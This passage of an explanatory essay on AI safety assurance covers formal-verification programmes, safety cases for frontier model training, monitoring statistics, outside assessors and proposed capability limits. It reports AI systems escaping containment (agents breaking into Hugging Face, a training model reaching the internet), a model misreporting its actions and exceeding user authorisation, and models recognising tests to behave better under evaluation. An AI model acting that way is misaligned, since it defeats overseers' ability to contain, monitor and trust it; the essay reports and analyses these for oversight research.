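The specification raises a similar difficulty, because "no serious harm to anyone" is hard to specify, unlike "no line above its rated load." Supporters propose starting with narrow tasks and partial specifications. AI systems have also become much better at writing machine-checked proofs since 2024, which helps with the verifier, but people still need to judge whether the world model and the specification are right.

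The largest public commitment to this approach is the Safeguarded AI programme, for which ARIA, a British government research agency, set aside £59 million. Dalrymple designed the programme, which has supported work on mathematical languages for world models and on applications such as energy networks. In 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit with about $30 million in initial funding. It aims to build a system that estimates how likely another AI system's action is to cause harm, so that the action can be blocked if the risk is too high. This system would give a less certain guarantee than a proof, but it could be used where nobody can write exact equations. Neither project has produced a guarantee for a general-purpose assistant.

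### Safety cases for frontier models

Developers of the most capable models, often called frontier models, have turned to safety cases, the structured arguments that UL 4600 calls for from driverless car makers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases covering the reinforcement learning stage of a model's training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls such cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines do not cover the use of a model after training.

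They ask for evidence of three kinds of protection. Alignment training should keep the model from learning to misbehave, for example by removing training tasks that it can pass by cheating. Containment should keep it inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Monitoring should catch any misbehaviour that still occurs.

According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone outside the group that wrote the safety case must then look for flaws in it and write a dissenting report, and the training team must respond. The senior reviewers include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the training run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. Staff must have a plan for pausing every affected run if they discover a flaw that undermines the safety case.

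Most of these rules concern who checks the argument and what happens when it fails. They would help expose a bad argument without showing what a good one would contain. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the list but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries about relying on lists of known risks.

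*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to deployment "in a given context", but a general-purpose model is used in too many contexts for one argument to cover. OpenAI's guidelines partly avoid this problem by covering only training, where the company controls the context.

Control over the surroundings also makes some conventional engineering possible. People can specify and test a sandbox without defining harm, and they may be able to prove parts of it correct, as was done with seL4. A training run, unlike an aircraft in flight, can also be stopped safely if something goes wrong. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI has built a control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command. The control works independently of the individual research tasks, so fewer faults can affect both, but an agent can still do a lot in 35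 seconds.

Containment has already failed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 September, a model in training got limited internet access through a gap in the network's settings. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI says the July incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. A model also needs wider access to be useful, so after training OpenAI depends more on the model's own behaviour.

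### What counts as evidence without proof?

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will assess four claims:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
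- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. Suppose a monitor finds no attempt in 60,000 tasks. If the monitor catches every attempt, the 3/n rule puts the true rate below one in 20,000 tasks. If it catches half, the upper limit is one in 10,000, and if it catches one in 100, the upper limit is one in 200. So as models become harder to monitor, evidence that developers collected in other ways also becomes weaker.

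Engineers can estimate how much a monitor misses by planting known cases, for instance by instructing a model to misbehave and counting how often the monitor flags it. This measures detection only of the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody thought to plant. The failures OpenAI found in its long-running model were of kinds its tests had missed.

Tests are also less reliable if a model can recognise them, because it may behave differently in use. Interpretability can help to check this. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers found features in the model associated with recognising artificial situations. When they suppressed these features, the model behaved somewhat worse in some tests. The original results had therefore been a little too favourable, and the researchers could estimate by how much.

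Tests can still justify refusing to release a model, since one clear failure is enough. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its tests found that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more willing to go beyond what users had authorised. Passing those tests would have been much weaker evidence that the model was safe.

Outsiders also need enough access to check the evidence. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. thezvi considers the four assessors good choices but says the arrangement falls short of the "employee-level access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

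On 30 November OpenAI proposed that the whole industry set limits on capability and cross each one only with adequate safeguards. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and lower perplexity means better prediction.

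Perplexity is easy to calculate, but Pachocki concedes that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI has published its models' scores, but outsiders can't verify them because the company calculated them on internal code.
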